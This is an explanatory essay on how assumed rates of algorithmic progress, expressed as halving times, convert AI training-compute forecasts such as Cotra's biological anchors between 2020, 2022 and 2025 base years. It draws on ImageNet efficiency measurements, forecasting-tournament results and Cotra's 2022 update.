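# How the assumed rate of algorithmic progress converts AI compute forecasts between 2020, 2022 and 2025 baselines

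## How a halving time becomes a conversion factor between base years

One way to forecast advanced AI is to treat computation as the main bottleneck. A forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train the system, projects how much developers will be able to afford each year, and finds the first year they can afford enough. The best-known forecast of this kind is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She forecast transformative AI (TAI), which is AI with an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution's, and used the human brain and its evolution as rough guides to the computation needed for training. Tom Davidson built on her work in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He forecast AGI, which he defined as AI that could readily perform roughly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

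Cotra's estimates of training compute assume the algorithms of 2020, and other forecasters have used those of 2022 or later. To compare the estimates, one has to assume how fast algorithms improve, and the published rates differ so widely that converting an estimate from a 2020 baseline to a 2025 one can mean dividing it by 4 or by 181.

### Why a compute requirement needs a base year

The unit in these forecasts is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Training FLOP is the total number of such steps in a training run, the process that fits a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) to data. FLOP per second instead measures the speed of the hardware. For language models, a standard approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where C is training FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training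 data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

Forecasters usually count compute in orders of magnitude (OOM) because the amounts span so many powers of ten. One OOM is a factor of 10, and 2 OOM is a factor of 100. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, summarised Cotra's report and listed median estimates from about 10^28 FLOP, if training resembles one human childhood, to about 10^41 FLOP, if it resembles the whole evolution of animals with neurons. The hypothesis Cotra considered most likely is centred on about 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

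How many FLOP a task needs depends on what researchers know about using them. In 2022, for example, Hoffmann and colleagues published a better rule for dividing a language model's training budget between a larger model and more data, replacing one from 2020. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the new rule cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models. An estimate for 2022 algorithms should include this saving, which an estimate for 2020 algorithms leaves out.

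Algorithmic progress is improvement of this sort, which lowers the FLOP needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The name is a little narrow, because Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts better data and training techniques along with better algorithms, since all of them let developers reach the same capabilities with less computation. Cheaper chips do not count, because they lower the price of a FLOP without changing how many are needed. The FLOP needed and the price in dollars can fall at very different rates. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the FLOP needed to reach one fixed accuracy at classifying images had fallen tenfold in four years. Entrants in a public contest cut the dollar price of reaching the same target by a factor of 184 in less than a year.

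A compute requirement is the FLOP that training a given kind of AI would take with the algorithms of a stated year, called its base year. The requirement is counterfactual, because nobody in 2020 could have paid for anything near 10^35 FLOP. In Davidson's version for Open Philanthropy, experts in 2020 get a very large quantity of compute and about two to five years to experiment with it and design a training run. They can tune and adapt what they have, but they aren't given the ideas the field found later.

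Moving to a later base year lowers the compute requirement, because algorithms will have improved by then. Cotra noted that this shifts the probability in her estimate towards smaller amounts of computation. So 10^35 FLOP in 2020 terms and 10^33 FLOP in 2025 terms may be the same forecast, and a reader who sees only the two numbers could mistake them for a disagreement of two orders of magnitude.

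### The formula

Researchers usually report the speed of algorithmic progress as a halving time, h, which is how long it takes for the FLOP needed to reach a fixed level of performance to fall by half. It is also the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency, because when training needs half as many FLOP, each one contributes twice as much. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) likewise treats a yearly halving of the compute needed as a 12-month doubling of effective compute.

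Start with a requirement R in base year A. After h years it is R/2, after 2h years R/4, and after n halvings R/2^n. Between year A and a later year B there is room for (B − A)/h halvings, which need not be a whole number. The conversion factor, by which one divides the old requirement, is therefore

conversion factor = 2^((B − A)/h)

with h in years. Taking the base-10 logarithm gives the same thing in orders of magnitude:

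OOM = 0.301 × (B − A)/h

where 0.301 is the logarithm of 2. To go back to an earlier base year one multiplies instead. At a halving time of eight months, 10^33 FLOP with 2022 algorithms becomes 8 × 10^33 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

Some publications give a yearly multiple m instead of a halving time. This multiple is the conversion factor for one year, so m = 2^(1/h) and h = 0.693/ln(m), where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. A halving every eight months is 2.83× a year, and 3× a year is a halving every 7.6 months. Because these rates are so close, "eight months" and "3× a year" often refer to the same estimate. For example, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (an essay by Anson Ho, February 2026) lists the eight-month result of Ho and colleagues as 3× a year.

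Percentages need more care because they follow different conventions. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, contrasts algorithmic progress of 200% a year with the 30% that older forecasts assumed. These are increases in efficiency, so they correspond to yearly multiples of 3.0 and 1.3, or halving times of 7.6 months and 2.6 years. Tripling efficiency each year reduces the compute requirement by 67% a year. Davidson's growth rates are instantaneous, as in continuously compounded interest. His 31% a year for software therefore gives a doubling time of about 2.2 years and a yearly multiple of 1.36, slightly more than the 1.31 that a simple annual increase of 31% would give.

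The table applies the formula to three halving times. Davidson took the slowest, 2.5 years, from Cotra's range. Hernandez and Brown measured 16 months for image classifiers, and Ho and colleagues estimated eight months for language models. The last column restates a requirement that is 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

| Halving time | Yearly multiple | 2020→2022 | 2022→2025 | 2020→2025 | 10^35 FLOP (2020) restated for 2025 |
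|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 1.32× | 1.7× (0.2 OOM) | 2.3× (0.4 OOM) | 4× (0.6 OOM) | 2.5 × 10^34 |
| 16 months | 1.68× | 2.8× (0.5 OOM) | 4.8× (0.7 OOM) | 13.5× (1.1 OOM) | 7.4 × 10^33 |
| 8 months | 2.83× | 8× (0.9 OOM) | 23× (1.4 OOM) | 181× (2.3 OOM) | 5.5 × 10^32 |

At the slow rate, moving the baseline from 2020 to 2025 changes the compute requirement little compared with the 13 OOM between Cotra's lowest and highest anchors. At the fast rate, the same move lowers it by more than 2 OOM, to a figure 45 times smaller than the slow rate gives. The gap between the two rates grows with the interval, and over ten years they give factors of 16 and about 33,000.

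The column for 2020 to 2022 allows a rough check. Hoffmann and colleagues' rule alone cut the compute needed for the largest language models by a factor of two to four, while a 2.5-year halving time implies only a 1.7× saving from all algorithmic progress in those two years. The 1.7× figure therefore looks low for the kind of system developers have been scaling up, though this does not refute the slow rate, which Cotra meant for transformative AI and not for language models.

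Base years are also less precise than the formula suggests. Cotra dated her report July 2020, and "2020 algorithms" could reasonably mean those of January or December. Moving the base date six months in either direction changes the conversion factor by a factor of 1.15 at the slow rate and 1.7 at the fast one. A conversion factor of 181 is fine for checking arithmetic, but the dates are only precise enough to support "about 2 OOM".

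### Putting the requirement and the available compute in the same terms

A requirement is only half of a forecast. The other half is the compute that developers have, and here algorithmic progress can enter in a different way. Instead of lowering the requirement as algorithms improve, one can leave it at its 2020 value and count each later FLOP as more than one. The result is effective compute:

effective compute = physical FLOP × algorithmic efficiency relative to the base year

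Effective compute is measured in effective FLOP (eFLOP). Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, an online forecasting tool, separates "physical FLOP", which depends on spending and hardware prices, from "effective FLOP", the amount that would give the same performance without the algorithmic progress. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. Putting a tenfold gain over five years into the formula gives a halving time, h, of 18 months.

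The idea goes back at least to Hernandez and Brown, who asked how much more compute it would have taken to match the leading models of 2018 by scaling up the models of 2012. Physical compute in the largest experiments had grown 300,000-fold over those six years. They estimated a 25-fold gain in efficiency and multiplied the two to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They warned that this was the more speculative part of their paper, since the 25 came from image classification and the 300,000 from a much wider set of systems.

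Effective compute has a base year just as a requirement does, and the two must match. Take the 10^35 FLOP requirement again and suppose, for the sake of round numbers, that the largest training run of 2025 used 10^26 physical FLOP. With a halving time of eight months there are two correct ways to measure the remaining distance:

- In 2025 terms, the requirement falls to 5.5 × 10^32 FLOP and the run stays at 10^26. The gap is 6.7 OOM.
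- In 2020 terms, the requirement stays at 10^35 and the run counts as 1.8 × 10^28 eFLOP. The gap is again 6.7 OOM.

A forecaster can either divide the requirement by 181 or multiply the compute by 181, since both have the same effect on the ratio of compute to requirement. Cotra let the requirement fall over time, while Davidson kept it fixed and let effective compute rise.

Setting the 2020 requirement directly against the physical FLOP of 2025 gives a gap of 9 OOM and leaves out five years of algorithmic progress. Restating the requirement for 2025 and also converting the 2025 FLOP to effective compute in 2020 terms counts that progress twice. This shrinks the gap to 4.5 OOM, because the total correction is 181 × 181, or about 33,000. A reader might make this mistake by comparing a requirement already restated for 2025 with a published figure for effective compute, without noticing that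 the figure is in 2020 terms. The comparison would then be wrong by more than 2 OOM even if both numbers were right.

### What the formula takes for granted

The formula has one free parameter, h, which is constant in the formula across years, tasks and scales of training. The definition of algorithmic progress does not imply that h is constant across any of these.

Multiplying a row's factor for 2020 to 2022 by its factor for 2022 to 2025 assumes a constant rate. If the halving time had been 16 months until 2022 and eight months afterwards, the factor for the full five years would be 2.8 × 22.6 = 64, which is in neither row of the table. Some fields do improve steadily. On a benchmark of 1,892 problems in mixed-integer programming (optimisation in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers), Hernandez and Brown reported that solver speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years, though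 the benchmark's designer was chief executive of a company that sells such solvers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) describes less regular progress in language models, with long stretches of small refinements and rare changes of architecture that bring most of the gain. In that case, the conversion factor depends on which years one converts between, as well as how many.

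The rate can also vary with the task, even within the same optimisation software. Koch and colleagues, whose work Ho and colleagues review, compared solvers from about 2001 with those of 2020. Excluding hardware gains, the newer programs were 9 times faster on linear problems and 50 times faster on mixed-integer ones. These closely related problems therefore had halving times of roughly 6 years and 3.4 years, and even the shorter is about three times the 13 months from the other benchmark. Using a single rate for all of AI is a stronger assumption than using one for optimisation software.

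This concern is even stronger for a system that nobody has built. The measured rates are mostly of catch-up progress, the fall in the FLOP needed to repeat a capability that some model has already reached. Forecasters need the rate for a capability that no model has, and may have to infer it from frontier progress, the gain in efficiency of the most capable models at the largest scale of training. Hernandez and Brown suspected that efficiency often improves faster before a capability first appears than after, because measurements that start with the first success miss the breakthrough that made it feasible. The error could also run in the other direction, because gains on different tasks do not compound. A threefold reduction in compute for translation one year and a threefold reduction for programming the next do not produce a ninefold reduction for either.

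The assumption about scale is perhaps the hardest to see, because it is built into the idea of a single efficiency multiplier. In the simple account, as Epoch AI explains it, better algorithms shift the line on a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute to the left, parallel to the old one, so they save the same factor of compute for small and large models. If the new line is steeper, the saving grows with the size of the run. Sorting a list shows how a saving can depend on scale. A simple method takes on the order of n² steps for n items, while quicksort takes about n log n on average. Ignoring constant factors, quicksort saves a factor of about 100 on a thousand items and about 50,000 on a million. For AI the extrapolation is far longer. The training run for the game-playing program AlphaStar, which Cotra used as her marker for existing systems, took about 10^23 FLOP,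 which is 12 OOM below the requirement in the example.

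## The 2020 ImageNet measurement: a halving every 16 months

The 16-month halving time comes from image classification, in which a program names what a photograph shows. The standard test was ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. From 2010 researchers competed each year on a part of it with 1,000 categories and over a million training images. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) that each photograph had only one label, even if it showed both a strawberry and an apple, so a program could give five answers and was right if any of them matched. A program's top-5 error is the share of photographs for which all five answers were wrong.

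In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet competition with AlexNet, a neural network with 60 million parameters. Its top-5 error was 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Most entrants used similar networks the next year.

### Training newer networks to AlexNet's accuracy

Hernandez and Brown measured how much computation later networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. They trained open-source versions of 15 networks, including AlexNet, and got figures for a sixteenth, EfficientNet-b0, from its developers. The target was 79.1% top-5 accuracy, which their version of AlexNet reached (the original AlexNet paper reported 83%). For each network, they multiplied the FLOP needed to process one image by the number of images in the training set and by the number of epochs (full passes through that set) needed to reach the target.

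EfficientNet-b0 needed about 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet. It took 4 epochs instead of 90, which is 22.5 times fewer, and about half the computation per image, at 0.39 billion FLOP instead of 0.77 billion.

OpenAI, the company where both authors worked, published a dated list of the networks that held the record. Here it is with the compute converted to FLOP:

| Network | Date | FLOP to reach the target | Reduction since AlexNet |
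|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 2.7 × 10^17 | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 6.1 × 10^16 | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 2.4 × 10^16 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 1.3 × 10^16 | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 1.0 × 10^16 | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 6.0 × 10^15 | 44× |

Since 44 is 2^5.46, the compute halved about five and a half times in 84 months, or once every 15.4 months. A straight line fitted to all six records on a logarithmic scale gives just under 16 months, the figure in the paper. If hardware efficiency had doubled every two years, as in the original Moore's law, it would have grown 11-fold over the same seven years.

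The pace within those years was uneven. The halving time was about 13 months up to GoogLeNet and 23 months from GoogLeNet to MobileNet. ShuffleNet then nearly halved the requirement in under three months. Six records are too few to tell whether this was a steady trend with noise or a series of jumps.

The 44-fold gain also depends on details of the training. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, and Hernandez and Brown calculated that stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. They also smoothed the newer networks' learning-rate schedule, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four while barely changing the final accuracy. The halving time is less sensitive than the total gain, since doubling or halving the gain would only move the halving time to 13 or 19 months, respectively.

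As a check, they tried a harder target, the 92.9% top-5 accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 network. They reported that the compute needed fell tenfold in about four years, with a halving time of 17 months, and were surprised that this was so close to the AlexNet result. This check is rougher than the main result. A tenfold fall in exactly four years would mean a halving every 14 months, and the compute figures on OpenAI's list differ by a factor of 23, although the list gives the reduction as a factor of 10.

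### Translation, games and optimisation

Hernandez and Brown found data for only a few other tasks, and efficiency improved faster on those than on ImageNet. In 2017, the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, matched a 2014 system at translating English into French with 61 times less compute, which implies a halving every six months. It also matched a 2016 translation system with nine times less compute, a halving every four months. Both comparisons end with the Transformer, so they measure one exceptional advance more than a trend. Over five years, a six-month halving time would give a conversion factor of about 1,000, compared with 13.5 for the ImageNet rate.

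Hernandez and Brown had data for games only over short intervals. AlphaZero matched its predecessor AlphaGo Zero at the board game Go with eight times less compute a year later, again a halving every four months. OpenAI retrained its system for the video game Dota 2 with five times less compute after two months, a halving every 25 days. Hernandez and Brown put these two results in a separate category because each came mostly from a single research group improving its own system. Part of the Dota saving wasn't algorithmic, since the game's publisher had kept changing the rules during the original ten-month training run.

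Ho and colleagues also cite Dorner (2021), an early measurement of programs that learn by trial and error in games and simulated physics. The experience those programs needed halved every 5 to 18 months, depending on the task and the level of performance. But experience is a different quantity from FLOP, and a program can use less of one by using more of the other.

For a longer record, Hernandez and Brown cited linear programming, where solver speed doubled every 13 months over 21 years. The benchmark may understate that rate because it stopped every search at 30,000 seconds, which made the slow early solvers look faster than they were. But Hernandez and Brown knew of no related field with faster measured progress over the period, so 13 months is closer to the fast end of the range for optimisation software than to the middle.

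### The survey of 2013

An older, broader survey, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), covers logical satisfiability, games, factoring, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. Grace concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware.

Forecasters often summarise her survey as a halving every 13 to 36 months, but that range comes from a passage in Cotra's report that Astral Codex Ten quotes, not from the survey itself. Cotra had decided not to examine the survey in detail and instead relied on the impression of Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who knew the results.

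The range fits only part of what Grace found. Some solvers for mixed-integer problems doubled in speed every year, slightly faster than the fastest rate in the range. Programs for logical satisfiability, which look for values that make a formula true, took about 10% less time each year, so a halving took six and a half years. Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year, roughly half of them from better hardware, but rating points don't convert simply into a halving time. If hardware doubled every two years, her overall conclusion would imply a halving every two to four years.

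Grace also thought her sample was biased toward fast progress, because people notice and report problems where progress is fast, and easily measured qualities may improve faster than the vaguer ones that matter. Her machine-learning evidence mostly predates deep learning, though she quotes the researcher Yann LeCun calling AlexNet's victory the recent "defining moment in computer vision". AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, noted in its summary of the survey that nobody had updated the findings since 2013 and that machine learning had sped up since then.

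### Estimating the rate without a fixed target

Two years after the ImageNet measurement, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the rate for the same task by a different method in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. They retrained nothing. Instead they took 124 image classifiers as their developers had published them, estimated the training compute of each, and fitted an equation that predicts accuracy from compute, the amount of training data and the year. The part for effective compute is

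log effective compute = a + b × (year − 2012) + c × ln(training FLOP)

where a, b and c are constants that the fit determines. Here b is the benefit of one more year of research, and c is the benefit of a given proportional increase in compute. Dividing b by c therefore shows how much extra compute a year of research is worth, and the halving time is 0.693 × c/b years. Their central values, 0.154 for c and 0.159 for b, give about eight months. When they repeated the fit on resampled data, the average was 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.40 months.

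That interval includes 16 months. Converting a compute requirement from a 2020 baseline to a 2025 baseline gives a factor of 5 at the interval's slow end, about 100 at the average, and about 120,000 at the fast end. The equation also assumes a constant rate, because Erdil and Besiroglu had too few early models to estimate each year separately. They warned against reading this assumption as evidence that progress had been steady.

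They gave two reasons why their estimated halving time was shorter than 16 months. One was that an old network retrained with modern software libraries benefits from later improvements, so the saving since that network was introduced looks smaller. This is convincing where the library provides better training settings, and Hernandez and Brown believed their AlexNet started from better initial values than the original. It is less convincing where the library only makes the hardware run faster, because that doesn't change the number of FLOP.

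Erdil and Besiroglu's other reason was that AlexNet's accuracy is a low target. Early methods can reach a low target with somewhat more compute, but they might need an astronomical amount to reach a high one. To show this, they estimated halving times for several levels of top-1 accuracy, which counts only a program's first answer. The halving time was 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, 6.7 months at 80%, 5.4 months at 84% and 0.67 months at 88%, which was about the best any model had achieved.

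Astral Codex Ten uses this tenfold spread to explain why Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress was too slow, on the grounds that AlexNet was an easy task compared with frontier AI. The estimates only partly support this explanation. At AlexNet's top-1 accuracy of about 63%, the newer method gives a halving time of under eight months, less than half the 16 months found by retraining. Most of the disagreement about ImageNet must therefore come from something other than the target accuracy, such as which models were chosen or how their compute was estimated. Nearly all of the tenfold spread also comes from the step from 84% to 88% accuracy, where the older methods may not work at any realistic scale.

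### Carrying the rate over to a harder task

AlexNet's accuracy was soon easy to reach. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning top-5 error fell to 6.7% in 2014 and 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers ended the classification contest. By then the leading developers were working on much higher accuracy, and a fixed target from 2012 measures little of that improvement. In Hernandez and Brown's data, ResNet-50 needed only 2.2 times less compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's 79.1% accuracy, although it went on to about 93%. VGG-11, also more accurate than AlexNet, needed 38% more compute to reach 79.1%. A halving every 16 months is therefore probably too slow a rate for capabilities at the frontier.

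Starting the measurement at AlexNet also understates algorithmic progress, because it excludes AlexNet's own breakthrough. Hernandez and Brown guessed that a new capability might be worth an efficiency gain of 100-fold or more. Multiplying the 44-fold gain over seven years by 100 would shorten the halving time to about seven months.

Other facts suggest that a halving every 16 months is too fast for a broader task. Thousands of researchers could test an idea on ImageNet and see at once whether it helped. Nobody can do that for transformative AI, so progress towards it has to come through substitutes such as image classifiers and language models, and some of the gains may not transfer. Hernandez and Brown also chose tasks that had attracted heavy investment and where the field agreed that progress had been large. They thought the same techniques might bring only small gains on certain reasoning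 tasks. Their count also covers only the final training run, so the 44-fold reduction leaves out the compute used in the automated search that helped design EfficientNet.

None of these effects has a reliable size, so Cotra had to judge the net correction. She decided that 16 months was too fast and lengthened the halving time to between two and three and a half years. For language models, at least, 16 months turned out to be too slow, since Ho and colleagues later estimated a halving every eight months.

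Their estimate has largely replaced the ImageNet figure in forecasts, and the upper end of the range now in use is higher still. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the improvement at roughly 2 to 6× a year, compared with 1.68× for a 16-month halving time, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, lists estimates from 3 to 60×. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) still holds performance fixed, but at several levels of capability instead of one.

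## Biological anchors, 2020: halvings every two to three and a half years

Cotra based the rate of algorithmic progress in her 2020 forecast on the only two systematic measurements she knew of, the ImageNet study and Grace's older survey. She lengthened the halving times they suggested and chose a separate value for each of her six estimates of the compute requirement. She also limited how far each estimate could fall by 2100. These limits have little effect at her own slow rates but a large effect if someone puts a faster rate into her model.

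### Six estimates of the compute requirement

Cotra's six hypotheses differ mainly in what they count as the brain's training.

The evolution hypothesis gives the highest estimate. It counts the computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons. According to Epoch AI, it assumes about 10^21 animals alive at any time, each computing about as much per second as a nematode worm.

The lifetime hypothesis gives the lowest estimate, because it counts only what one brain computes from birth to age 32. Cotra's central figure for the brain is 10^15 FLOP per second, or about 10^24 FLOP over those years. Her median for training is 10,000 times higher, at 10^28 FLOP, partly because human-made devices tend to be less efficient than natural ones, and partly because a low figure would have made it quite likely that a training run the size of AlphaStar's could already produce transformative AI.

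Three more hypotheses concern neural networks that do about as much computation per second as a brain. For these Cotra used a formula with three factors:

training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. D is the number of data points in training. H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, roughly how much experience the model needs before one can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. H may be about a second for predicting the next word and could be months or years for running a research project.

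She set F at 10^16 FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain, to allow for the shortcomings of 2020 network designs. D depended on the model's size, so she estimated that first. Existing networks performed between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter for each input, and she expected a transformative model to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs per second. Her central estimate was therefore 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses. For a model of that size, a scaling law fitted largely to language models gave about 10^13 data points.

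H was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty, so she divided its range into three. Short horizons run from one second to about 17 minutes, medium horizons to about 12 days, and long horizons to about 32 years. The logarithmic midpoint of the short range is about 32 seconds. Multiplying the central values gives 10^16 × 32 × 10^13, or about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. Cotra multiplied whole probability distributions instead of single numbers and got a median of about 10^31 FLOP.

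The sixth hypothesis keeps the brain's computation per second but assumes only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Such a small model needs far less data, but each data point takes years of subjective experience, and the median estimate is about 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Cotra gave the three neural-network hypotheses a combined weight of 65% and reserved 10% for the possibility that all six estimates were too low.

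### A different rate and a different ceiling for each

Cotra assumed that each requirement would fall at a steady rate and then level off as it approached a ceiling on total improvement. The table lists her assumptions and the factor each halving time implies for moving the base year from 2020 to 2025. These factors use the plain formula, which ignores the levelling off.

| Hypothesis | 2020 median (FLOP) | Halving time | Room to improve by 2100 | 2020→2025 factor | Restated for 2025 (FLOP) |
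|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 2 OOM | 2.7× (0.43 OOM) | 3.7 × 10^27 |
| Short-horizon network | 10^31 | 3 years | 2 OOM | 3.2× (0.50 OOM) | 3.1 × 10^30 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 3 OOM | 3.2× (0.50 OOM) | 9.4 × 10^32 |
| Medium-horizon network | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 3 OOM | 5.7× (0.75 OOM) | 5.3 × 10^33 |
| Long-horizon network | 10^38 | 2 years | 4 OOM | 5.7× (0.75 OOM) | 1.8 × 10^37 |
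| Evolution | 10^41 | 2 years | 5 OOM | 5.7× (0.75 OOM) | 1.8 × 10^40 |

On Cotra's assumptions, none of the estimates changes by a full order of magnitude in five years. Epoch AI's account of her report lists a median of 10^32 FLOP for short horizons and 10^37 for long ones, each one order of magnitude away from the figure in the table. Confusing the 2020 and 2025 baselines therefore causes a smaller error than confusing the two versions of her medians.

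The halving times also differ between hypotheses, so her forecast has no single conversion factor. Cotra thought that if training a transformative model already takes little computation, further savings should be hard to find and there should be less room for them (quoted in Hadshar, 2023, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*). She therefore gave the lowest estimate the slowest rate and one of the two lowest ceilings, and the highest estimate the fastest rate and the highest ceiling. As a result, the range of her medians narrows from 13 OOM in 2020 (10^28 to 10^41) to 10 OOM in 2100 (10^26 to 10^36).

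This is a reasonable guess, but no measurement supports it. A limit of 2 OOM seems low for eighty years of research, since the one long machine learning record she had, for ImageNet, showed a 44-fold gain, or 1.6 OOM, in seven years. Her short-horizon figures allow even less improvement. She described the room to improve as about 2 OOM, but her median for 2100 is 3 × 10^29 FLOP, only 1.5 OOM below its starting value.

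At Cotra's rates, the lifetime hypothesis takes 23 years to reach its ceiling of a hundredfold improvement, which is 6.6 halvings at 3.5 years each. The other hypotheses reach their ceilings after 20 to 33 years. After that, the compute requirement stops falling. Without a ceiling, a halving every two years would reduce a requirement by 12 OOM between 2020 and 2100, whereas Cotra allowed between 3 and 5.

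At Ho and colleagues' rate for language models, a halving every eight months, 2 OOM takes only 4.4 years. The lifetime and short-horizon estimates would therefore have used up eighty years' worth of improvement by the end of 2024. The medium-horizon estimate, with 3 OOM of room, would reach its ceiling in early 2027, and even the evolution estimate would reach its own in 2031.

The eight-month rate therefore conflicts with Cotra's ceilings as well as her halving times. Changing only the halving time in her model gives a conversion factor of at most 100 for the lifetime hypothesis between 2020 and 2025, whereas the formula without the ceiling gives 181. One could defend the ceilings by arguing that much of the progress on language models does not carry over to transformative AI, but that is also an argument against using the eight-month rate for transformative AI. If the progress does carry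 over, a 2 OOM ceiling is too low.

### Why she lengthened the measured halving times

In a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints, Cotra gave two reasons for expecting slower progress on a transformative task: researchers can't work on it directly, as they did on ImageNet, and a transformative model may need several abilities that improve separately, such as vision, language and motor control. Suppose each of these three abilities takes a third of the training compute, and researchers work on them in turn, taking 16 months to halve the compute for each. The total then halves only after 48 months. If three groups work at the same time at that pace, the total still halves in 16 months. The second reason therefore depends on research effort being spread thinly and on improvements in one area doing little for the others. The Transformer is a counterexample to the latter assumption, since researchers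 developed it for translation and later used it for images.

Both reasons suggest slower progress, but neither establishes how much slower. Lengthening the halving time from 16 months to 24 multiplies it by 1.5, while lengthening it to 42 multiplies it by 2.6. Cotra acknowledged "massive room for judgment" in this choice. She expected many readers to change her numbers, and some to think she should have shortened the halving times instead.

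Her model has four main components: the 2020 compute requirement, algorithmic progress, the price of computation and spending on it. She wrote that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress and had done very little research into its trends. Astral Codex Ten later blamed this input for most of the forecast's error.

Her halving times also cover only one part of what she meant by algorithmic progress, the steady improvement of existing methods. The other part is breakthroughs, which could make an impossible or astronomically expensive training run feasible. If a breakthrough came between two base years, the formula would understate the conversion factor by however much the breakthrough had saved.

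### What the forecasting tournament implied

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. For one related question, participants forecast the factor by which training efficiency on ImageNet would have improved over AlexNet by the end of 2024 and by the end of 2030. Hadshar used the superforecasters' median answers to calculate a halving time of 1.6 years between the two dates. That gives a conversion factor of 8.7 over five years, higher than any in Cotra's table.

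On the other inputs, the superforecasters expected slower change than Cotra did. They thought the price of computation would halve every 4.1 years and spending on the largest training run would double every 8.4 years, compared with Cotra's 2.5 years for both. Using their medians in her model reduced the chance that enough compute would be affordable by 2050 from about 46% to about 20%.

Hadshar points out, though, that the comparison on algorithms is weak. The tournament question was about image classification, the sort of narrow task on which Cotra expected faster progress. It also covered only six years and produced a single rate, while her forecast ran to 2100 and had six.

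Hadshar tried to correct for the narrow task by estimating how much Cotra had lengthened the halving times in her own evidence. If Cotra raised the fast end of her range from 14 months to 24, she multiplied it by about 1.7. Multiplying the tournament's 1.6 years by the same factor gives 2.72 years, which is well within Cotra's range, and a five-year conversion factor of 3.6. Most of the apparent disagreement could therefore come from the adjustment, but this calculation does not support the adjustment itself, because Hadshar took the 1.7 from Cotra's own numbers.

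Changing the halving time from 1.6 years to 2.72 hardly changed the model's output. The ceilings on algorithmic progress may partly explain this, if Hadshar kept them when adapting Cotra's spreadsheet. If a compute requirement can fall by at most 3 orders of magnitude, it reaches that limit after 16 years at the faster rate and 27 at the slower one. From then on, both rates give the same result.

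The forecasters were not an independent source of evidence either, since their halving time of 1.6 years, or 19 months, was in effect the measured 16 months plus a little. Their written reasons show that extrapolating past growth gave answers above the median, so the median forecaster expected the ImageNet trend to slow. Some noted that the field had turned from efficiency to very large models, and others that there might be a hard limit on how little compute it takes to train a good image classifier. The tournament closed at the end of October 2022. In December, Erdil and Besiroglu published an estimate of about nine months for the same task.

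### The update of 2022

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She did not publish new halving times with this update, and in 2023 Hadshar still listed hers as 2 to 3.5 years.

She now thought the simple trend was too slow. Her original forecasts for algorithms, prices and spending were extrapolations she hadn't thought about very hard, and they ignored how much people were investing in research. If AI products made money, companies would pay for more research, and progress would speed up. AI systems might also take over parts of AI research well before they were transformative. Either effect would shorten the halving time over the years, which a formula with a constant h can't represent.

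The update also lowered the compute requirement by changing what the model had to do. In 2020 Cotra had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work in machine learning, which might take a smaller model and shorter training horizons. Her requirement therefore fell even assuming 2020 algorithms. Attributing the whole difference between her 2020 and 2022 estimates to two years of algorithmic progress would give far too fast a rate.

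In another correction, she decided that she had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. This is a one-off change of about 1 OOM, equivalent to more than five years of algorithmic progress on any row of her table. It raises the amount of compute developers can afford without changing how much they need.

### Whether the estimates really describe 2020 algorithms

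David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter on Astral Codex Ten, raised a more basic problem in 2026. Converting a requirement from 2020 to 2025 makes sense only if the original number depends on the algorithms of 2020, and the brain's computation doesn't. A forecaster who used the brain's computation as the requirement would have got the same number in 1980 as in 2020, as if algorithms hadn't improved in forty years. To avoid this, Cotra had to estimate how far the algorithms of 2020 fell short of the brain.

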